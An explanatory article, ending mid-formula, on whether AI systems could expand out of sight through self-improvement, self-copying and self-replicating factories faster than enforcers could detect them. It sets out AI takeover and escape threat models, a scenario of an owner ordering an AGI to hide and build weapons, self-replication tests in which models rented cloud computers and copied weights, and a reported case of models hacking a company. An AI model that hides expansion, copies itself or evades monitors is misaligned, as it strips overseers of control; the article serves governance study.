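# Whether AI systems can be kept from expanding once machines can build more machines

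## The claim and where it comes from

A governance order is a set of rules and enforcers meant to bind AI systems and their owners. Proposed orders for advanced AI include treaties between states, licensing laws, and arrangements in which many AI systems hold one another in check. A governance order works only while no member can grow strong enough to ignore the rest, and some writers doubt that this condition can last. They argue that once machines can build more machines without people, an AI system could expand out of sight until nobody could stop it. The rules would then hold only if somebody noticed every such project in time.

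This worry centres on self-replicating production, in which a set of machines can together make all their own parts and assemble more such sets without human labour. No such system exists today. Car and chip plants use many robots, but people design, repair and supply them, and each plant buys parts from a long chain of other firms. Claims about what a self-replicating plant could do are at best engineering estimates, and claims about such plants in other star systems are speculation.

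### The exchange on LessWrong

The claim comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, a web forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. In August 2024 Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, announced a paper there that he had written with Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. Goldstein's post, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level AI systems that can pursue goals in the world on their own. In the law-review version, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving such systems the right to make contracts and hold property, so that they gain more from peace than from conflict. Salib and Goldstein also treat these rights as the groundwork for any duties that law might later place on AGIs.

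Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), objected early in the thread. He wrote that even people without a conscience mostly obey the law because their powers are limited and they need collaborators. An entity that can copy itself and make itself smarter, he argued, needs nobody once it has enough resources. Property rights might delay a takeover and give the system time to gather the resources for one more likely to succeed.

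The discussion resumed more than a year later, when a user called pataphor joined. Pataphor had recently published *When the AI Dam Breaks* (2025), which recommends testing how AI systems behave under a framework of rights and responsibilities. A reader of that post had pointed pataphor to a debate in which Mark Miller defended a "Madisonian" system, named after James Madison, the American statesman who wanted the branches of government to restrain one another. In Goldstein's thread, pataphor proposed a similar system in which AI systems would hold property, sign contracts and be legally responsible for their own actions. They would also have their own reasons to stop any one of them from dominating.

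The claim appears in the reply to pataphor. Herd almost certainly wrote it, since pataphor greets him by first name when answering the follow-up. The reply's date is less certain. LessWrong's *AI Rights & Welfare* index dates Goldstein's post to 1 August 2024 and lists only six comments, which matches the early part of the thread. Pataphor learned of Miller's system under a post about a report of 17 September 2025, so the reply was probably written on or after that date.

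Herd argued that checks and balances work among people because human abilities are limited. Someone who wants a great deal of power has to recruit others, found organisations and collect resources. Other people see this happening, join forces to prevent it, and then go back to competing under the usual rules. AI systems, he said, can replicate, share memories and identity across copies, and control any number of bodies. To keep checks and balances working among them, somebody would have to "notice every instance of attempted expansion" and pre-empt each one. He hoped this was possible.

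Pataphor doubted that AI systems could expand so easily. Copies of a system that operate separately have different experiences and may turn on each other, each knowing its rival intimately, while copies that stay perfectly in sync amount to one system with more places to attack. AI systems that got rid of humans would still have to fear one another, and they would need to run the servers and the electricity grid themselves, which takes maintenance robots, excavators, transport for raw materials and much else.

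Herd conceded that a stable balance among several AGIs is possible, and he wanted to see more work on it. But he expected that robots would fairly soon be able to restart industry without people, and called it unrealistic to hope for more than ten years before then. In the long run he saw no way to "monitor all of space". He preferred a single dominant power, or a small fixed coalition, that would keep AGI from spreading at all, though he said he would love to have his mind changed. He gave no model or measurement to support any of this, so the ten-year figure is one commenter's guess.

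The underlying disagreement was about what a plan must cover. Pataphor objected that no defence can be good enough against an opponent who by definition always has a better move, so planners should set such opponents aside. This might be called the Zeus problem. Herd answered that a plan which leaves out real possibilities ends in disaster later. Self-replicating production falls between these positions because it is hypothetical, but nobody has defined it as unbeatable. A factory that copies itself still has a mass, a power demand and a growth rate, which engineers can try to estimate.

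### The terms of the argument

Herd used the word "expansion" for several different processes. One is self-improvement, in which an AI system raises its own capability or that of its successors by writing better software, obtaining more computing power, or both. Another is physical expansion, which is growth in the factories, robots, power plants and other equipment that the system controls.

How far a production system can go without outside help depends on its closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply for itself. A farm that grows its own food and burns its own wood, but buys its tractors, has high closure for food and heat but none for machinery. A system with high overall closure can still depend on a few outside supplies. Suppose a plant makes 99 percent of its parts by weight but buys the computer chips that control its robots. If chip deliveries stop,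 the plant will soon run out of chips and be unable to copy itself. An outsider could also notice the purchases.

Doubling time is the time in which a stock of machines, or any other growing quantity, becomes twice as large. If a stock starts at size N₀ and doubles every T days, then after t days its size is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

People tend to misjudge this kind of growth. If a patch of water lilies doubles every day and covers a pond on day 30, it covers half the pond on day 29 and about 3 percent on day 25, when a passer-by would see mostly open water. Real factories would not double so regularly, since they can run short of materials or room, but the example shows why a project might look harmless until shortly before it is very large.

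The last term is the seed, the smallest set of equipment from which a hidden project can grow by itself. Low closure makes the seed larger. For example, if a workshop cannot make chips, whoever hides it must also hide a chip plant or a big store of chips. The danger the argument describes is therefore very different if a seed fits in a shipping container than if it fills an industrial district.

### The argument step by step

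An "attempt" here means any single project of forbidden self-improvement or physical expansion, whether an AI system undertakes it alone or on a person's orders. Herd's reasoning is as follows.

1. A governance order fails if one member can outgrow all the others together.
2. AI systems can do this by self-improvement or by physical expansion.
3. Self-replicating production would allow physical expansion wherever there is energy and matter.
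4. An attempt that nobody notices may become unstoppable.
5. So a governance order lasts only if its enforcers catch every attempt in time.

Herd did not number his steps, and he left the first and fourth mostly implicit. The first applies to people as much as to machines, since a constitution does little to restrain a general whose army is stronger than everyone else's. Herd's case for treating AI differently rests on the second step. A general needs soldiers, who can refuse orders or reveal his plans, while an AI system that runs copies of itself may need no recruits. Pataphor's point about copies falling out with each other is relevant to this step, because much of the difference would disappear if copies were as unreliable as soldiers.

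Herd thought self-improvement on existing computers was possible in the near term, but expected self-replicating production only in the long term. A critic might therefore dismiss the third step because they believe complete closure is centuries away, but that objection doesn't address self-improvement in existing data centres.

The third step widens the search the most. Herd's examples were sites underground, elsewhere in the solar system and around other stars. The only requirement he mentioned was energy, but machines also need material. Much of the Earth's crust offers that material, and how much usable energy a hidden site could draw is a separate engineering question. Before self-replicating production exists, inspectors can concentrate on existing advanced industrial sites and the goods that move between them. Afterwards, if Herd is right, no list of existing factories would be complete.

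The fifth step does not quite follow from the fourth, which holds only that a missed attempt *may* become unstoppable. Some attempts would stall for lack of a part, and enforcers could miss those without harm. They could also miss the early months of a serious attempt, provided they found it while they could still stop it. They need to act within the detection window, the time between when they could first notice a growing project and when they can no longer stop it. Herd's demand that someone notice every instance is therefore a little stricter than his reasons support. But an enforcer looking at a small, concealed project may be unable to tell whether it would stall if left alone.

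The number of attempts is not fixed either. Pataphor's main suggestion was to offer AI systems a future good enough that few would want to risk it on a secret build-up. Fewer attempts would mean fewer chances to miss one, which counts in the proposal's favour, but it would still be necessary to look for them. Herd worried that with a great many AGIs in existence, at least one would try, and on his premises one success is enough.

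A different objection to legal rights for AI often appears beside Herd's. In a comment on *When the AI Dam Breaks*, Williawa argued that people could control AI systems weak enough to live under human law anyway, while systems strong enough to police their peers could discard the law. That argument depends on how strong AI systems are, as a group, compared with humans. Herd's would apply even if humans and AI systems began as equals and nearly all of them wanted the rules to survive, because it depends on whether one of them could get ahead of the rest without being noticed.

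### An ambiguous sentence

Right after writing that every attempted expansion would have to be noticed, Herd wrote, "AIs have more routes to doing that than humans do." The words "doing that" could refer to expanding or to noticing, but he meant expanding, because his next sentences list ways to expand: first self-improvement on existing computers, then self-replicating production. On this reading, the sentence is a reason for pessimism, because each additional route is another thing to watch.

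The sentence could also be read as a reason for hope, though Herd did not intend it that way, because AI systems might be better than people at spotting expansion. A program can read records all day without tiring, and many copies can read different records at once. Pataphor relied on a similar idea, suggesting that a secret build-up of servers would probably strain an electricity grid somewhere and that an AI monitor could pick up such symptoms early. Pataphor had in mind "Scientist AI", a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a system with no goals of its own, which would have no motive to side with the systems it watched. Nobody in the thread tested whether such a monitor would work.

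The outcome depends on how quickly a project grows compared with how quickly somebody would find it. If AI opens ten new ways to expand and enforcers can search no more than they can now, Herd's pessimism looks well founded. If the same advances let enforcers search far more than before, they could keep pace or even gain an advantage.

### Herd's scenario of 2024

Herd had described a hidden build-up before, in a 2024 LessWrong post titled *If We Solve Alignment, Do We Die Anyway?* The post assumes that researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment, so AGIs do what their owners tell them. Unless someone prevents it, such systems spread to more and more owners. Sooner or later, one owner may tell an AGI to hide, improve itself, and build factories and weapons out of rivals' sight. Herd feared that whoever did this first would probably win, which gives even a peaceful owner a reason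 to consider it.

The scenario is a chain of conjectures, and its hidden factories need the same self-replicating production that nobody has built. But it shifts the main threat from the AI system to its owner. In the exchange with pataphor, the danger was mostly an AI system with its own purposes, and Herd held that humans would not keep a place for long in a balance among AGIs unless the systems cared about human welfare or at least followed instructions. In the 2024 scenario, the system follows instructions perfectly, and the danger comes from what its owner tells it to do. Property and contract rights would do little to restrain such a system, because it is not acting on its own interests. A governance order would have to deter the owner, and its enforcers would have to watch people and governments as closely as they watch AI systems.

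## How AI systems could expand in ways people cannot

A person who seeks power depends on recruits because nobody can double their own intelligence or work in two places at once. An AI system would need far fewer helpers for some kinds of growth, but almost as many for others. Its routes to growth, roughly in order of how soon it could use them, are better software on computers it already has, more copies on more computers, hired people and rented factories, and factories of its own.

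### Better software on the same computers

Improving software takes electricity, research work and compute (computing power, usually counted in specialised AI chips or in arithmetic operations). An AI system could invent better training methods, test them, and train an improved version of itself or a successor that does more with each chip. The system does not have to buy or build anything, so no supplier receives an unusual order. But it still depends on whoever owns the data centre, pays for the power and can turn off the machines.

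*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops that could drive an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress becomes very fast because AI systems design their own successors. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and training data of later AI systems. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips, which run more capable systems, which design still better chips. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots mine raw materials and build and run chip factories, which increases the number of chips. According to the paper, training a leading new model currently takes about three months, while improvements to an existing model, such as further training on a narrow task, take much less time.

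Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in that order, because software work is entirely virtual while chip production involves many kinds of physical labour. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough. "Effective compute" counts better algorithms as extra chips.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop would accelerate by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
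|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold (10¹²) |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to make the chips | About 65% | About a millionfold (10⁶) |
| Chip production | Years to build new chip factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold (10⁵), using energy captured on Earth |

A loop accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the output, because each round then takes less time than the one before. For software, Davidson and colleagues estimate 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, but their range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes values well below 1, at which the loop would fade out. The trillionfold figure is no more certain. It is based on the assumptions that the first AI system on a par with top human experts will need about 100,000 times more arithmetic to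 train than a person needs to learn, and that software could then become ten million times more efficient than the human brain. The paper's summary gives a figure ten times higher.

### The state of self-improvement in late 2026

A hidden project could not openly hire researchers or order chips, so it would matter a great deal whether the software loop can speed up without them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out the condition for this. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less compute it takes to train a model of a given capability. Let Ȧ be the speed at which A improves, and C the capability of AI systems. An elasticity, written ε(Y, X), is the percentage by which Y changes when X rises by 1 percent. In their basic model, algorithmic progress accelerates on fixed compute and human labour if

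ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The term ε(Ȧ, A) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The product measures how much AI contributes, since better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems find more algorithms. If the sum is below 1, the project still improves, but at a falling rate.

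Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on how much engineers reportedly benefit from AI, they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 percent since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to a factor of about 2.4 and 15 percent to about 4. However, the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will reach the threshold in the near future.

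Even a self-improvement loop that crosses this threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if that stage eventually needed no compute, training as a whole would be only twice as efficient, and the rapid improvement would end there. AI systems might also become much better at optimising algorithms without getting better at other practical work. Such a system could outdo every human AI researcher and still be unable to run a mine, so self-improvement would not necessarily prepare it for physical expansion.

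The main evidence from inside a company comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Leading a task here means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with staff on more than 90 percent of the work, and it did not work without them in any measured area.

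Anthropic reported these figures itself, and Claude helped produce them. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. The share of tasks automated is also a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done. Human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic when The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If people must still do a fifth of a job at their old pace, the whole job can get done at most five times faster, however fast the machines are.

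METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, judged in May 2026 that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and framing of a survey on model use, and pointed out that research could speed up a great deal before AI does all of it.

A later METR analysis, published on 5 November 2026, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic itself found no sustained twofold acceleration. Both could be true if the doubling is recent. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions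 to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis, so it is hard for others to check. Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the software loop sustains itself, since extra chips and staff can also speed up a company's work.

### More copies on more computers

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large file of numbers. Making another copy takes only as long as transferring the file and starting the program, and the copy has all the skills of the original. A human organisation that wants another engineer has to train one for years or recruit one from another employer.

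This route mostly requires compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a companion paper to that of Davidson and colleagues, estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans, counting better models as well as more computers to run them on. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year. Companies have chosen and paid for the growth in AI, so the figure shows how quickly machine labour can multiply when its owners want it to. A system acting alone would have to rent chips, steal access to them or persuade somebody to provide them.

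The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested some of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. Its *RepliBench* (2025) divides self-replication into getting money and computers, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on a new machine and keeping the copy running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the families, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

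In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave success rates above 60 percent for two newer models. AISI had not seen models try to replicate spontaneously, and it thought an attempt under real conditions was unlikely to succeed. The tests took place in controlled settings and mostly covered separate steps, so a high score does not mean a model could carry out the whole sequence against companies trying to stop it. But models have improved a great deal since 2025. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions that OpenAI found its own models had hacked the startup Hugging Face. After a model gets into a computer, its copy still has to survive there once the owner starts looking for it.

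Extra copies of an AI system would still depend on the people who run data centres and power stations. They would also compete for a limited stock of chips, which grows only as fast as people make more.

### Hired people and rented factories

An AI system with money could get physical work done long before it had capable robots. It could order from manufacturers, lease a warehouse and pay people to install machines. This would let it use skills and equipment that others took decades to accumulate, but it would have to work at the pace of ordinary business. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but that producing as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year. They base the one-year estimate on how quickly chip revenue has been doubling at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

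On this route an AI system most resembles a human who seeks power, since it needs workers, suppliers, landlords and banks. A human conspirator can operate without telling most employees the plan, but must trust at least a few people to run the front companies and move the money. Copies of an AI system could do those jobs instead, so there might be no human insider to change sides, even if hundreds of people had each seen an invoice, a delivery or an odd construction job.

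The property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would make much of this activity lawful, which could make an attempt to expand harder to tell from ordinary business. But AI systems that traded under their own names would also leave accounts and contracts that an inspector could compare with what they had built.

### Factories of the AI system's own

The most distant route, still hypothetical, is for an AI system to own the whole chain of production. It would need a seed, a supply of energy and raw materials, and robots able to do the work that people now do in mines, workshops and chip plants. With high enough closure, the system would no longer need suppliers who could cut it off. Davidson and colleagues expect chip production to be the last of their three loops to start, partly because robotics has advanced slowly. They think it is the most likely to accelerate once it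 starts, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones for as long as materials last.

The Earth's surface is the easiest place to begin, since roads, ores and power lines are already there. An underground site would hide the buildings, but the AI system would have to excavate it, bring in energy and remove the waste heat. Far more sunlight is available in space. Davidson and colleagues calculate that capturing all the energy the sun emits would allow about a billion times more chip production than Earth-based energy would. That is a physical limit, and plans to approach it are speculative. Any such project would also have to start with a launch from Earth, so an AI system without its own rockets would need to use someone else's.

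An AI system could therefore start improving its software with very little help, but it would need to obtain a great deal of equipment from other people before it could become independent. How vulnerable this makes it depends on how much the software loop achieves. In one scenario Davidson and colleagues consider, software progress alone is too weak to accelerate, and AI advances gradually as industry expands. Many countries and companies would take part in that expansion and have some power over it. In their rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in chipmaking before progress slows. One country or even one company could then gain power before others had time to react.

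### Reasons an AI system might hold back

All of this assumes that an AI system would want to grow. Salib (2024) doubts this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. People have reason to fear a system that is more capable than they are and has different goals. He argues that an AI system has the same reason to fear its own successor.

Salib gives the example of an AI system that people train to make paper clips. Because it earns rewards for bending metal into clips, it may come to value the bending itself. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient, comes to value casting, and takes the metal. Reusing the rewards did not protect the original system, because the goals a system acquires in training can differ from what it was rewarded for. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI agent earned rewards for opening chests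 with keys. During training, there were always more chests than keys. In a new setting with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

Whether an AI system would stop for this reason depends on the order in which it gains certain abilities. Salib expects it to understand the danger before it can improve itself, and to be able to improve itself before it can make a successor share its goals. He points out that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that AI systems of roughly human ability would prefer to pause at that level. They might cooperate to maintain the pause, for example by showing one another their code.

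Salib acknowledges that the barrier would fall once an AI system could align its successors to itself. People may also push AI forward whatever the systems prefer. This is already happening at Anthropic, which wants better models and has had Claude do a growing share of its research. That growth is little evidence of what an AI system would choose on its own. In Herd's 2024 scenario, an owner gives the order, so a system that follows instructions would improve itself despite the risk to its own goals. And a system that refused to create a smarter successor could still buy chips, hire workers or build factories. Salib's argument is a reason to expect fewer attempts at self-improvement by AI systems acting alone, but much less reason to expect fewer attempts that people order.

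Copying has its own drawbacks, which pataphor raised in the discussion of AI rights. If AI systems had to pay for the computers they run on, each copy would need to cover that cost by doing something useful for people. Many copies offering the same service would lower its price, so each new copy would compete with the original, as a human clone would if it took the original's clients. Salib partly supports this, since a system whose goal is to bend metal itself gains nothing when a copy does the bending.

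The hosting fee would slow a law-abiding system's expansion but would not set a fixed limit on it. A copy that earns more than it costs helps pay for the next one, and copies can avoid competing by doing different jobs. Copies that aim for the same outcome, no matter who achieves it, also have less reason to become rivals. The fee is also a weak restraint on secret projects, because it applies only to copies that somebody knows about. An AI system running on stolen computers, or on those of an owner who wants it to expand, would not pay it.

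## How fast self-replicating production could grow

A stock of machines grows when it makes new equipment faster than the old equipment wears out. Suppose a factory worth $1 billion makes $0.5 billion of new factory equipment a year. After two years it has made a second factory's worth, provided the new equipment stands idle until then. If each new machine starts work at once, growth compounds and the stock doubles sooner. The doubling time is then

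T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g,

where g is the growth rate per year. With g = 0.5, T is about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the equipment also wears out each year, g falls to 0.4 and T rises to 1.7 years.

No real factory could grow this way alone, because the value of its output includes the value of the inputs it bought. A plant that buys $80 million of motors and chips and sells $100 million of robots has added only $20 million of value. An estimate of how fast self-replicating production could grow therefore has to include the suppliers, their suppliers, and the mines and power stations they depend on.

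### Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tried to estimate how fast such production could grow in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online articles. He began with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He added data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. He then assumed that AI systems and robots do all the work people do now, while every other production method stays the same. His "current technology" therefore includes full automation of human work, which nobody has achieved.

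An economy with a single industry shows how the calculation works. Say that a dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, that another 10 cents goes to replace worn-out equipment, and that producing it takes equipment worth 80 cents. That leaves 50 cents for expansion, so the economy can grow by 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63 a year. For many industries, let x be the list of their outputs. Then

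x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

where A gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and K the equipment each industry needs. In words, all output goes into further production, replacement or expansion. Only one mix of industries lets them all grow together at the same steady rate. That rate is the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, and it is the fastest an economy with these methods can sustain if it reinvests everything.

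In the fastest-growing mix of production, construction makes up almost 20 percent of output, compared with about 5 percent in the present US economy, and machinery makes up 17 percent, compared with about 1 percent. Robots and data centres together make up only about 2 percent.

Binder's central result is a growth rate of 0.79 a year, which would make an economy 2.2 times as large in a year. He assumes that plants run day and night except for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency. The table shows how the rate changes as he adds costs and delays one after another.

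| Added at each step | Growth per year, current operating hours | Growth per year, running day and night | Doubling time, running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (labour is free) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

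Robots and compute make little difference to Binder's growth estimate because he expects both to be cheap. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working around the clock, does the work of about four people. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, which pays for the body in six weeks. A server with its share of the data centre costs about $425,000 and replaces some 130 workers if a middle estimate of the human brain's computing power is right, but plausible estimates of that power differ by a factor of ten thousand. When Binder makes robots ten times as expensive and assumes that AI needs ten times as much compute, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. His summary for general readers, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), claims that a tenfold rise in these costs would have no significant effect. That understates a drop of two-fifths, although the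 economy would still double in about a year and a half.

Among raw materials, oil is the main constraint. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. But building four times today's stock of equipment would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that switched entirely to nuclear power would grow at about 0.50 a year at the costs projected for 2030, and one that ran on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at about 0.45. Binder has since agreed that four hours of storage would not be enough.

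Equipment in a half-built factory produces nothing, and this delay matters more when the economy grows faster. An economy that doubles every ten months loses more than one doubling on anything it ties up for two years. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews could build a factory in three to six months. The average part would then wait about half that long, since parts would keep arriving until just before the factory opens. The table uses a more cautious average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

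Consumption is the least certain item because no industrial statistic shows how much the owners of an automated economy would choose to consume. Rivalry between owners could reduce their consumption. In his summary, Binder finds that an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

The series therefore gives a growth rate for an economy that has already automated all its work. Binder acknowledges that forecasts of slow growth may be right if full automation never comes, but he regards that as a question about technology, not economics. A note posted with the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly said that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

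### The years before growth becomes fast

Today's economy produces many consumer goods and services but few machine tools, so it could not start doubling every year as soon as the right AI appeared. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled this shift industry by industry, holding living standards at their present level. He treated energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If plants ran day and night and new equipment started operating immediately, energy output would double in 2.4 years. With realistic delays and saving, doubling would take four to five years.

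With half of output reinvested and a half-year delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes only 2.3, because by then the economy has the machinery industry it needs. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, if plants run day and night.

Binder also worked out a simpler case, in which investors build a separate automated sector inside an ordinary economy. Each year they put a fraction s of national output Y into the sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Its equipment after t years is worth

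K(t) = (sY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

If investors put 13 percent of national output into the self-replicating sector, about the share the United States now invests in physical equipment and buildings, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 percent, it still doubles in about twelve years, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own output. For the United States, though, 0.1 percent is roughly $30 billion every year, which the sector can spend on anything the rest of the economy sells.

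### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar, who also worked on the three feedback loops described earlier, had reached a similar figure by rougher methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They assumed present-day machinery controlled by cheap, abundant AI.

One of Davidson and Hadshar's estimates compares US manufacturing's yearly output with its capital stock. According to national statistics, the sector added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (the published text has "bn" by mistake). Dividing the stock by the yearly output gives a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, mainly based on their guess that AI direction could make the same equipment two to four times as productive.

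The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best workers might be worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of an existing factory, and robots that multiplied would soon need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. This raises the doubling time to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then lower it to about one year because AI could do the design and office work that may account for half of a robot's cost.

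They trust this second calculation less, and their appendix ends with a vaguer figure of "a few years". Their agreement with Binder is also weaker support than it looks, because Binder helped suggest comparing output with equipment. Both calculations divide roughly the same output by roughly the same capital, so it would be surprising if their results differed much.

### Growth with different technology

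Binder based his first estimate on production methods that suit expensive human labour. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he let the automated economy choose among methods that firms use now or have used since 1947. A steel mill in 1947 used more labour and less machinery per ton than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robots did the work. Automated plants could also do without offices and use cheap equipment that wears out early. With these changes, Binder estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is confident that plants could do without offices, but much less sure how flimsy their equipment could be.

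Delays set a limit on such improvements. If machines can make a times their own value each year and new ones take τ years to enter service, the growth rate satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ).

If machines could make ten times their own value in a year but each new one took six months to install, the stock would grow at a continuous rate of only about 2.65 a year, not 10. To double much faster than every few months, an economy would have to build and install things faster, not just have more productive machines.

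Davidson and Hadshar look further ahead with learning curves, which show how costs fall as an industry gains experience. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved with every three doublings of production. Forethought therefore expects between one and five doublings of the robot stock before robots become half as costly to make and the growth rate doubles. Taken literally, this leads to absurd results, because if the first three doublings took a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that sunlight could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots on Earth, a billion times as many as people had built by 2025. By then the doubling time would be a few days with a slow learning curve, a few hours with a middling one, and less than a second with the fastest. A factory cannot double in under a second,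 so the curves must flatten at some point, but we can't work out where from the curves themselves.

As a check, Davidson and Hadshar compare machines with animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests to them that machines with some intelligence might eventually do the same. Critics pointed out that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, so machines might be quicker still. But a rat colony that doubles in six weeks eats grain that somebody else grew and delivered, while a self-sufficient industrial system would have to produce its own inputs. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how fast machines could be assembled than of how fast a whole self-sufficient economy could grow.

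Energy gives a firmer basis for calculating the limit on growth. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day needs ten days to replace that energy. Panels that powered their own production could therefore add at most a tenth of their number each day. Binder estimates that solar power with present technology takes about 1.6 years to replace the energy used to make it, including all the energy its suppliers use. That alone would keep the growth rate of an economy that ran on solar power below 0.64 a year.

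Binder then designed a solar system for rapid growth, with very thin panels that last one year instead of 25. Some of its components, including the light-absorbing layers, are not yet in large-scale production. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After adding the energy and time needed to build its factories, Binder calculates that the system could double every 16 days. His other versions could double every 9 to 23 days. These figures apply only to energy supply. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about robots and chips, which need longer supply chains.

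### Closure and imported parts

A self-replicating factory cannot keep growing if it lacks the parts for its next copy. A 1980 NASA study described a factory on the Moon, never built, that would copy itself from lunar soil. Rockets would deliver a seed of about 100 tonnes, roughly the load of four shipping containers, and the factory would mine, refine and assemble the rest. The designers expected Earth to keep supplying small parts that were hard to make, such as electronics, and did not aim for full closure. Engineers often call such imports "vitamins" because a system needs only small amounts of them but cannot do without them.

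Carl Feynman proposed a much smaller system in *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). His "Autofac" is a metal box about a metre in each direction, with a small robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools inside. It would run on grid electricity, and an AI in a distant data centre would control it. He estimates that a human machinist would need about a year to build a complete machine shop. Tools at a fifth of the usual size work five times as fast, a robot can work four times as many hours, and clumsiness might double the time. The result is

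1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years,

or about five weeks per copy. No one has tested the design, and Feynman expects that building it would take a large project and many years.

By weight, the Autofac consumes 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent other materials, including wire, grinding wheels and all the electronics. Once a group of Autofacs had its own steel mill and windmills, each new copy would still need a "starter pack" of about one kilogram from outside. A reader objected that weight is a misleading measure because the starter pack takes far more skill and effort to make than the steel. Measured by value or by number of production steps, closure (the share of its inputs that the system makes itself) would be much lower than 98 percent.

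The import has a large effect on growth. If one Autofac is to double n times and each copy needs v kilograms of vitamins, the project needs

v × (2ⁿ − 1) kilograms

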